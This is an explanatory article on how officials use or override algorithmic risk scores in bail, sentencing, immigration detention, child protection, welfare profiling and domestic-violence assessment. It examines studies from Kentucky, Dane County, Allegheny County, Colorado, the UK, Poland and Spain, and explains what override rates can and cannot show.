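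This memo is good evidence that objections influenced the 2014 version. It explains less about the changes of February 2015, which followed new priorities announced by President Obama. The agency replaced most measures of flight risk, such as community ties, with measures of recent entry and other enforcement priorities. At least one change was more lenient, since minor traffic offences such as driving without a licence stopped counting towards the public-safety score.

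Objection rates also changed with the political climate while the algorithm stayed the same. Over the year after the 2012 election, the rate fell from about 30% to just over 15%. As the 2016 election approached, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. After the officers' union announced its support for Trump on 26 September 2016, the objection rate in low-risk cases jumped from an average of 26% to 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after.

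This history is another reason not to infer that a tool influences officials from the fact that they agree with it. Officials may agree with a tool more often because they have learned to follow it, or because its designers have adjusted it to recommend what officials were already doing.

### The threshold as policy

Whoever decides which action goes with which score sets policy for thousands of cases at once. In Kentucky, elected legislators did this openly by passing a statute, while at ICE, managers did it by changing software, and officers still formally decided each case. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as transparently as any other policy change.

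Evans and Koulish (2020) argue in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE's algorithm followed political preferences, although it was presented as a measure of flight risk and danger, and that it therefore lost its constitutional justification. But political choices in a scoring system are not always a fault, because even with perfect predictions, someone would have to decide how much risk justifies detention. Evans and Koulish's objection is strongest when an agency builds its enforcement priorities into the score, because officers and detainees may then mistake a policy for a finding about the person.

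ICE has since left much less room for individual assessments. In July 2025, it issued guidance claiming that it can detain anyone who crossed the border illegally, even years ago, without a bond hearing (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). If detention is mandatory, a flight-risk score cannot affect whether someone is released.

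Courts have mostly rejected this position. By 25 September 2026, more than 500 federal judges had ruled against the government in some 20,000 cases, according to *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026). Nine of the 11 federal appeals courts to rule on the policy had also found against it, and the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to consider it.

### Where influence is weak or fades

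A recommendation can change a decision without much effect on the outcome. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the same Kentucky law and found a substantial change in bail setting but only a small increase in releases before trial. Some defendants would have paid the bail and gone home anyway. The change in bail setting also faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's estimates cover only the first two years, so they don't establish a permanent effect.

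Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for some nonviolent felonies. The tool recommends alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) reports that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

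Judges resisted the tool partly because of how it treated age. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides the tool for a 19-year-old may agree with its prediction and still consider him less to blame than an older man. Whether such overrides improve decisions depends on the purpose of the sentence.

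For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly disregarded the tool, and some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local court routines, poor presentation of the information, and changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of opposition.

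These cases suggest that a recommendation has more influence when it reaches officials at the moment of decision and carries some authority. A Kentucky judge heard the recommendation during the bail call and could cite the legislature to defend her decision. An ICE officer who departed from the recommendation had to contend with a supervisor. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each condition contributes.

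### Can a score change how much risk matters?

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether an agency can provide predictions alone and leave all value judgements to its officials. They asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans, and showed a risk assessment to only some of them. Green and Chen distinguished changes in how risky participants thought a case was from changes in how much that risk affected their decisions.

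The assessment improved participants' predictions, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial setting, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, they became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%.

Suppose an official normally refuses a loan when she thinks the chance of default is above 40%. A score could correct her estimate of an applicant's risk from 45% to 35%, which should lead her to approve the loan. But if seeing the score also makes her worry more about default and less about the family's need for a new roof, she might lower her cutoff to 30%. She would then refuse the loan despite having a better estimate of the risk.

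Laypeople don't have a judge's training, caseload or reputation, so the experiment's percentages may not apply in court. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a score is neutral when it comes without a recommendation. An agency that displays the chance of default, but no comparable figure for the benefit of the loan, draws attention to the risk even if it recommends nothing.

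## When people overrule a score, do they decide better?

Albright measured how much recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky, which leaves open whether judges decided better when they followed the software or when they overrode it. Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing a woman charged with theft, and the judge detains her. She can't miss a court date or shoplift while she is in jail, so nobody learns whether the tool was right about her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Child-protection agencies have a version of the same problem. If nobody visits a family, a child's injuries may go undiscovered, but a visit may prevent the harm that the tool predicted.

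Estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved can be badly wrong if they are based on the defendants whom judges released. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge releases 90 and detains the ten who worry her, and police rearrest nine of the 90. The court's records can't show how many of the ten would have been rearrested if released. If six would have been, following the tool would have led to 15 rearrests instead of nine. If none would have been, the judge jailed ten people without preventing any rearrests.

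Judges also override scores for reasons unrelated to prediction. A judge who accepts a tool's ranking of defendants but wants to release fewer people than its designers did will override it often, without claiming to predict any defendant's behavior more accurately.

An override can improve on a prediction only if the official has useful information that the tool lacks. In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what affects judges but not the tools into informative details that nobody records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. The tools leave plenty of room for improvement. In studies, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

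### Bail judges in a large city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on the quality of overrides. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. In about 16% of cases, the new-arrest score was 6, which produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

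The law allowed these judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested ("misconduct" in the study). This makes their decisions easier to evaluate than sentencing decisions, where a judge may knowingly accept a higher risk out of mercy for a young defendant.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

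effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores

A judge who differs from the tool only in how many people she wants to release gets a result of zero. A positive result means she chose worse than the tool would have, and a negative result means she chose better.

Court records show how often the defendants a judge released committed misconduct. They can't show what the rate would have been if the judge had followed the tool, because judges detained some of the people with low scores. Angelova and colleagues estimated that rate from differences between judges. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined who heard which case, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everybody with a score below some cutoff, her cases would show the misconduct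 rate for that whole group. Without such a judge, the rate can be extrapolated. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14% for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues did this for a range of cutoffs, to match the release rates of all 62 judges.

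The method relies on the line continuing in the same direction, but it doesn't have to continue far, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without this assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. They kept the 90% figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, but this figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could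 be below half.

The judges seem to have detained many of the wrong people. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, whereas an estimated 14.7% would have done so if everybody had been released. Releasing everybody would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13% of all defendants to almost 15%, because the judges released only 83% of them.

### What set the better judges apart

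Luck alone would make some of the 62 judges look good, so Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When the earlier half predicted that a judge's misconduct rate would be one point worse than the tool's, the judge's rate in the later half was on average 0.69 points worse. Much of the difference between judges therefore persisted.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, and the study has no firm explanation.

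The two groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed this model of themselves, which suggests that the other information they considered was useful. The worse judges did worse than the model of themselves, so they would have decided better by sticking to their own usual response to the recorded facts.

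The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, such as a threat to a witness. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey, they gave race far more importance when setting money bail than the better judges did, and gave less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

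These comparisons are less precise than the overall result. The estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the "better" group included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and some of them probably did do worse. The evidence that judges differed in skill is good, but it is not strong enough to decide which particular judges may override the tool.

Overrides can lead to worse decisions outside the courts too. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. But they also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

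### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. Every case had a recommendation, so they could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen it.

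| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where the judge never saw it, so the recommendation didn't cause most of the agreement in the right-hand column. Showing it to the judge raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. The judge then set cash bail more often for people the tool classified as risky and less often for everyone else, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

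Random assignment also helps with the missing outcomes. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it. Only the first error can be observed. But because chance determined which cases came with a recommendation, about the same number of people per 100, N, would have caused no trouble on a signature bond in both groups.

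Suppose that N of 100 people would behave well if given a signature bond. Without the recommendation, the judge gives 70 of the 100 a signature bond, and 60 of them behave well while ten don't. The judge's errors are those ten bonds and the cash bail set for the other N − 60 people who would have behaved well, which makes N − 50 errors in total. With the recommendation, the judge again gives 70 people a signature bond, but 62 behave well and eight don't, so the total is N − 54. The recommendation has prevented four errors per 100 cases, whatever N is. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

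In the actual trial, the recommendation influenced some decisions but did not change the overall error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone, though they could only calculate a range of possible results because the software never set bail itself. Even so, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made when predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

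### Can both bail studies be right?

The tool did better than most judges in the city but worse than the judge in Dane County. This may be partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold until it released as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations at the threshold the county used. These were harsher than the judge's decisions, with cash bail recommended in about 36% of cases and set by the judge in about 25%.

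An invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that 15 of 100 defendants would be rearrested if released.

| Who decides | Detained | Needlessly detained | Released and rearrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Tool, detaining as many people as the judge | 20 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Tool, with its own threshold | 36 | 27 | 6 | 33 |

The tool is better than the judge at telling risky defendants from safe ones, yet its recommendations produce more errors than her decisions. That comparison also depends on counting both kinds of error equally. Someone who considers a rearrest more than three times as bad as a needless detention would prefer the tool's recommendations, at its own threshold, to the judge's decisions. This doesn't prove that the threshold caused the result in Dane County, but it shows that a tool can distinguish risk better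 than a judge and still produce more errors.

The choice of judge could also matter. In *Better Together?* (2026), a study of child protection, Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County experiment evaluated only one judge. If about one judge in ten outperforms a tool, as in the city, the judge evaluated may have been one of them.

The studies also addressed somewhat different questions. The Dane County trial tested whether seeing a recommendation improved decisions. In the city, every judge saw the scores, so the results can't show whether those judges would have done even worse without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

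### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that an ethics board would be unlikely to approve as an experiment. Workers at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It separately predicts whether the child will be taken into care and whether someone will report the child again. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

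The county later found that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often by returning a zero where a family had a record. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers did not trust the screen completely. They investigated some reports more often than others with the same displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others.

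Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Below the highest range, they treated overestimated reports much like correct ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that the software marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato and colleagues re-examined the fault using regression analysis. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases that required a supervisor's approval, although workers still overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

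This is evidence that people can compensate for wrong scores, but it doesn't show that they noticed a problem with the software. Workers could still listen to the caller's account and open the original records, which still held the information that the fault had turned into zeros. A worker who read that a family had been investigated three times before might have sent someone out regardless of the score. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong.

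The tool changed which families the county investigated. Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the county adopted it, but among reports whose correct score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, the share rose from 58% to 71%. So workers had not guarded against bad scores by ignoring all scores.

### A trial that measured harm to children

Agreement with a corrected score doesn't show that a decision helped a child, so Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure whether children were better off. Their randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

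The county's social workers met each weekday morning in teams of about five. They read out a report, looked up the family's history, and decided together whether to send an investigator. For a random half of households, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. It predicted the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, which was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model used several hundred facts about the family's past, almost all of which workers could already look up, but nothing about the new allegation. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

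Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Grimon and Mills's index of harm, which combines six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, also fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Teams still investigated about 30% of reports, so the improvement did not come from visiting more families.

The improvement didn't come from following the score either. Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate with or without the tool, but with it they picked different children at a given score. Among the children they chose not to investigate, later harm was lower when teams had the score, which suggests that they passed over fewer children in danger. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when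 teams had the tool, up from 6% without it.

A score predicts how likely harm is, while a team wants to know whether a visit would prevent it. A child may score 20 because of a long history of neglect, but another visit may achieve little if an investigator went to the house last month. Another child may score 3 but live with a new adult whom the caller describes as violent. A team that understands what the score measures can leave the first case with the people already working on it and investigate the second.

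In their meeting notes, teams with access to the score were more likely to write about siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the tool may have helped by quickly summarizing the past, which left workers with more attention for what had changed. The reduction in harm was concentrated among complicated reports, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history.

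### Would the score have done better alone?

State law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial had no group in which software decided. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom workers had investigated, but whose scores fell below that cutoff, would have come to no extra harm without the visit. This assumption favours the software, perhaps heavily. Even so, they estimated that the software would have done slightly worse than teams with access to the score, unless a visit prevents an implausibly large amount of harm. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

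They also considered, as a compromise, requiring the agency to investigate every child above a certain score. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to suffer far more harm than average before teams had the tool, but only slightly more than average once they had it. Teams with the tool were already finding most of the children a compulsory rule was meant to catch.

### How strong is the evidence from Colorado?

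The 21% fall has a p-value of 0.068, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. This misses the usual 5% standard. The combined index just meets it, at 0.046, but Grimon and Mills specified only its six components in advance, not how to combine them. None of the six meets the standard on its own, though all moved in the right direction. The trial detected no change in how often children were reported again or taken into care.

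Some results also changed between drafts. An earlier version reported a highly significant reduction in disparities between groups of children, which turned out to depend on a problem with a software command. In the February 2026 version, the estimated reductions are still large but could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills also removed 544 children from the sample after finding that the teams discussing them had not used the tool. The trial took place in one fairly prosperous and mostly white county, and belongs to a research programme that the tool's lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, helps to run.

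Vaithianathan also co-wrote a study with less encouraging results. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a similar score in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the study found that access to the score led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk reports. Its effects also faded over time.

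These findings are easier to reconcile with the Colorado trial than they seem. The tool in Colorado barely changed investigation rates at each score, and Grimon and Mills found its benefit when they looked at what happened to the children. But the fading is a reason for caution about any trial that lasts 17 months.

### Selective adherence

Some overrides depend on who is being scored. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For example, a judge might accept a low score for a white defendant but look for reasons to doubt the same score for a Black one. Her overall override rate can hide this difference. If she overrides 5 of 100 recommendations to release white defendants and 15 of 100 for Black defendants, her rate is 10%, the same as a colleague who overrides 10 of 100 in each group.

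Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Albright's 2019 paper on Kentucky. Judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more, so white defendants benefited more even where no individual judge treated the two groups differently. Neither difference proves that judges were applying a stereotype, since they may have known things about the defendants that the score left out. Still, the result was a wider gap between Black and white defendants after the state introduced the tool.

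The city study comes closer to showing that judges rely on stereotypes. After hearing about someone else's violent crime, the worse judges became harsher, mainly toward defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for such crimes. An official who overrides a low score for that reason is using information about other people that the tool lacks.

Child-protection staff did not show the same pattern. In Allegheny County, workers' overrides did not differ by race or income, and disparities were substantially smaller than if the county had followed the scores alone. In Colorado, teams without the tool investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at about the same rate. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain, but teams may have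 reconsidered unsupported suspicions when they saw a low score. But if the county had followed only the score, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

### Conditions that favoured discretion

Private information helped when it was relevant and the tool didn't already have it. Colorado's tool had no data on the current allegation, partly because the county couldn't upload the text of reports to the state's servers, so workers always had something to add. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving a tool more data is not always better when a person makes the final decision, because it can leave her unsure what she can add. But the bail judges also had private information, and most would have done better without it. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching judges which additional facts deserve attention, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but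 they haven't tested this.

Staff also did better when they understood what went into the score. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised on examples. One involved a clear allegation that a child with no history had been sexually abused, which the law required them to investigate however low the score. In another, a child had a long history, but the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect. The tool never explained individual scores, but workers knew that it summarised the past and could judge what it had missed. The Dutch benefits reviewers who knew only that software had ranked a claim as risky had no such basis for judging the score. In Allegheny County, workers could check the records themselves and had learned to do so before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits who have never worked without a score will be as good at recognising a wrong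 one.

The evidence for group discussion is weaker. A team has several people who might remember a family or question a hasty conclusion, and Colorado's teams had to agree before closing a report. Some disparities shrank more in larger teams, but the reduction in harm did not clearly depend on team size, and the county had not assigned workers to teams at random. No social worker in the trial used the score without a team, so the trial can't show whether one person with the same information would have decided as well as a team did.

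## Why is agreeing with the score easier than disagreeing?

At Allegheny County's hotline, a worker who wanted to close a high-scoring report needed a supervisor's approval, while one who wanted to investigate it did not. Rules like this mean that an official who goes against the software faces more work and scrutiny, whether or not that decision is wise.

The caseworker in the home-care example could face several of these obstacles to disagreeing at once. Her screen already has three visits a week filled in, and she can accept that proposal with one click and is never asked to explain it. To grant daily visits, she has to change the entry, type a reason and wait for her manager to approve it. A log records each change under her name, and every month her manager checks who made the most changes.

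A small calculation shows what these costs can do. Imagine that she would put in 20 minutes of extra work to avoid a wrong decision, whichever way the mistake goes. Let w be the chance, in her view, that the program's proposal is wrong. Accepting it then costs her 20w minutes on average. Overriding it costs her 20(1 − w), since she may be the one who is wrong, plus c minutes of paperwork. She overrides when

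20w > 20(1 − w) + c, which means w > 0.5 + c/40

With no paperwork, the caseworker overrides whenever she thinks the proposal is more likely wrong than right. If she has to spend ten minutes writing a reason, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure the proposal is wrong. If getting approval takes another ten minutes, she has no incentive to override even when she is certain. A caseworker who cared more about avoiding mistakes would override when less sure. If the city required a ten-minute written reason for either decision, agreeing would take as long as overriding, and she would again override whenever she was more than 50% sure.

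### The Home Office tool

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends what staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the documentation after a year of information requests. According to its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

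Privacy International argues that both features push officials towards acceptance. This is clearer for the unequal explanations. A longer period for changing a rejection gives managers more time to reverse it, but it might also make a hesitant official more willing to reject, because she can change her mind later.

The Home Office defended the tool to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. An accepted recommendation leads to no action until someone enters it in the main casework system. The Home Office also said that IPIC recommends which cases to prioritise, and never whether to grant an application or bail.

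The Commissioner accepted this account after reading the unredacted documents. But he was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of them secret, which did not require him to find out how carefully staff check recommendations. The second step does make a careless click less dangerous. But the Home Office's account does not address the unequal explanations, and the screen can make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it even if a user guide encourages staff to reject.

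A rule of this kind also produces lopsided records. When an official departs from the software, the file explains why, and a supervisor or lawyer can criticise that explanation, while an acceptance may leave them nothing to criticise. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons. Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and another tool in August 2025, in a submission that Computer Weekly puts at 94 pages. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* (2026) describes a report by the Open Rights Group, another campaign group, that also discusses IPIC. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions.

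### Poland's three profiles

Scores in Polish job centres were hard to depart from because they determined which kinds of help an unemployed person could apply for. Between 2014 and 2019, staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer and entered their answers. The software gave each answer 0 to 8 points and used the total to assign one of three profiles, each tied to certain kinds of help, according to GISWatch, a yearly review of digital rights.

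The interview left staff little room to describe a person. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. If a man had a bad back, a sick mother and no bus to the nearest town, only one of these could be recorded as the main obstacle. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

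Clerks could change a profile, but the rules made this difficult, according to HIIG, and in many cases the profile blocked specific kinds of help. A project summary from NCN, Poland's public funder of basic research, notes that two of the three profiles could shut people out of some programmes unless the clerk changed the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that the legal acts named the three profiles without setting out how the scoring worked. It is hard to argue that points are wrong for a particular person when the rules for awarding them are not public.

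Staff applied the system even when they disliked it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

The Human Rights Commissioner brought the main legal challenge to the scheme in the Constitutional Court, chiefly because the government had decided which data the tool would use, when parliament should have done so by statute. Clerks' discontent was not the formal ground. The government then moved to scrap the scheme.

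### When the form fixes the reasoning

Software can make one line of reasoning easier than another without producing a score. The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who are too disabled to work. Examiners who make the first decision on a claim must use the agency's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The tool takes them through the five steps in the regulations, from whether the claimant is working now to whether she could do some other job. It then turns their answers into a standard explanation of the decision.

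The data scientist Eli Talbert points out in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that the examiner's explanation later becomes a key part of the record that administrative law judges and federal courts review. If the screens leave no room for an argument that the law allows, the argument won't appear in the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner considered and rejected it or had nowhere to enter it.

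A hypothetical form asks how many hours a day a claimant can stand and accepts only one number. The examiner has read that she can stand for six hours on some days and not at all on others. He can enter 3, roughly her average, and move to the next screen, or he can look for somewhere else to explain that her ability varies. If he enters 3, a court may later read that she can stand for three hours a day and have no reason to doubt it.

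Talbert's main evidence is a software update. Without amending the regulation, the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently settle a claim using one rule from its tables relating work capacity to disability. The update may well have prevented mistakes, and a fixed sequence of screens also keeps a tired examiner from skipping a step. The example proves that an agency can change how all its examiners apply a rule by changing a program, but it is weaker evidence that eCAT has kept valid arguments out of anyone's claim.

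Talbert wants agencies to disclose how mandatory systems order and limit the reasoning officials may use, and to consider consulting the public before making major changes to those systems. He would exempt minor changes to screens and workflow.

### Spain's 95%

Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Police officers enter her answers in a set questionnaire, and the software gives a risk level. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reports in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, although it is only a recommendation. Because a woman's protection depends on the risk level, Eticas concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm.

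Spain's Interior Ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on just 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That objection is fair for Eticas's claims about women's experiences, and Eticas acknowledges that its sample was unrepresentative. Eticas also points out that the ministry refused its offers of a free internal audit. The 95% figure is better supported because Spanish officials gave the same number, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

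Several explanations fit that figure. Professor López-Ossorio, who defends VioGén, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool for a long time tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls the system's performance reasonable, but notes that few police have training in gender-based violence and that some follow the result blindly. Officers might also reach the same level as the tool on their own in most cases, because they work from the same answers.

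At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. A low rating therefore doesn't mean a woman is safe, but we can't tell from these deaths whether officers would have done better without the tool, or how often an officer suspected a rating was too low and left it unchanged. If most women receive one of the two lowest ratings, many of those killed will have had one of those ratings even if the tool ranks women's risk well.

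### What an override rate can and cannot prove

Consider two offices that each handle 1,000 cases with the same kind of tool.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agree with the tool | 970 | 970 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Decisions that would have agreed without the tool | 900 | 500 |
| Net influence | 70 | 470 |

The first office already decided much as its tool recommends, so the tool added 70 agreements, while the second office's tool added 470. An auditor who sees only the override rate would conclude that the two tools steer their offices equally.

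The net figure can understate how many decisions the tool changed. In the first office, staff working alone would have disagreed with the tool in 100 cases. If the 30 overrides were all among those cases, the tool changed 70 decisions. But if staff accepted the tool's recommendation in all 100, the overrides must be cases in which they would have agreed if working alone, perhaps because a high score made them suspicious. The tool would then have changed 130 decisions, 100 towards its recommendation and 30 away from it. By the same reasoning, it changed between 470 and 530 decisions in the second office.

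A tool can have a large influence even when staff often override it. Suppose staff would have agreed with its recommendation in only 200 of 1,000 cases without seeing it, and agree in 600 when they do see it. They override 40% of recommendations, but the tool has changed at least 400 decisions. Dane County's trial could measure influence because it withheld the recommendation in half the cases. Spain's 95% agreement rate has no such comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the algorithm makes the decisions or officers just happen to agree with it.

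Override rates are more useful when working conditions change but the cases don't. Suppose the first office drops its written-reason requirement for a random half of its staff, and their override rate rises from 3% to 8%. That would mean the requirement had been preventing about 50 overrides per 1,000 cases. Similarly, Eticas reports in audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database that officers raise the risk level in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. An officer's workload doesn't change the danger a woman faces, so the drop suggests that some officers accept scores they would otherwise have raised, though Eticas lacked the data to say how many.

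A low rate of changes can also affect many people. If officers changed 5% of the five million Spanish assessments, they changed about 250,000.

### Departures that no log records

An override log can also miss what staff actually do. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people who work on pretrial decisions in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Virginia's pretrial officers score defendants and send judges a report recommending release or detention. They may override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a short written justification, but under state guidelines they should not do this in more than 15% of cases. One officer who frequently overrode the tool told Riley that his compliance rate was "reviewed from time to time".

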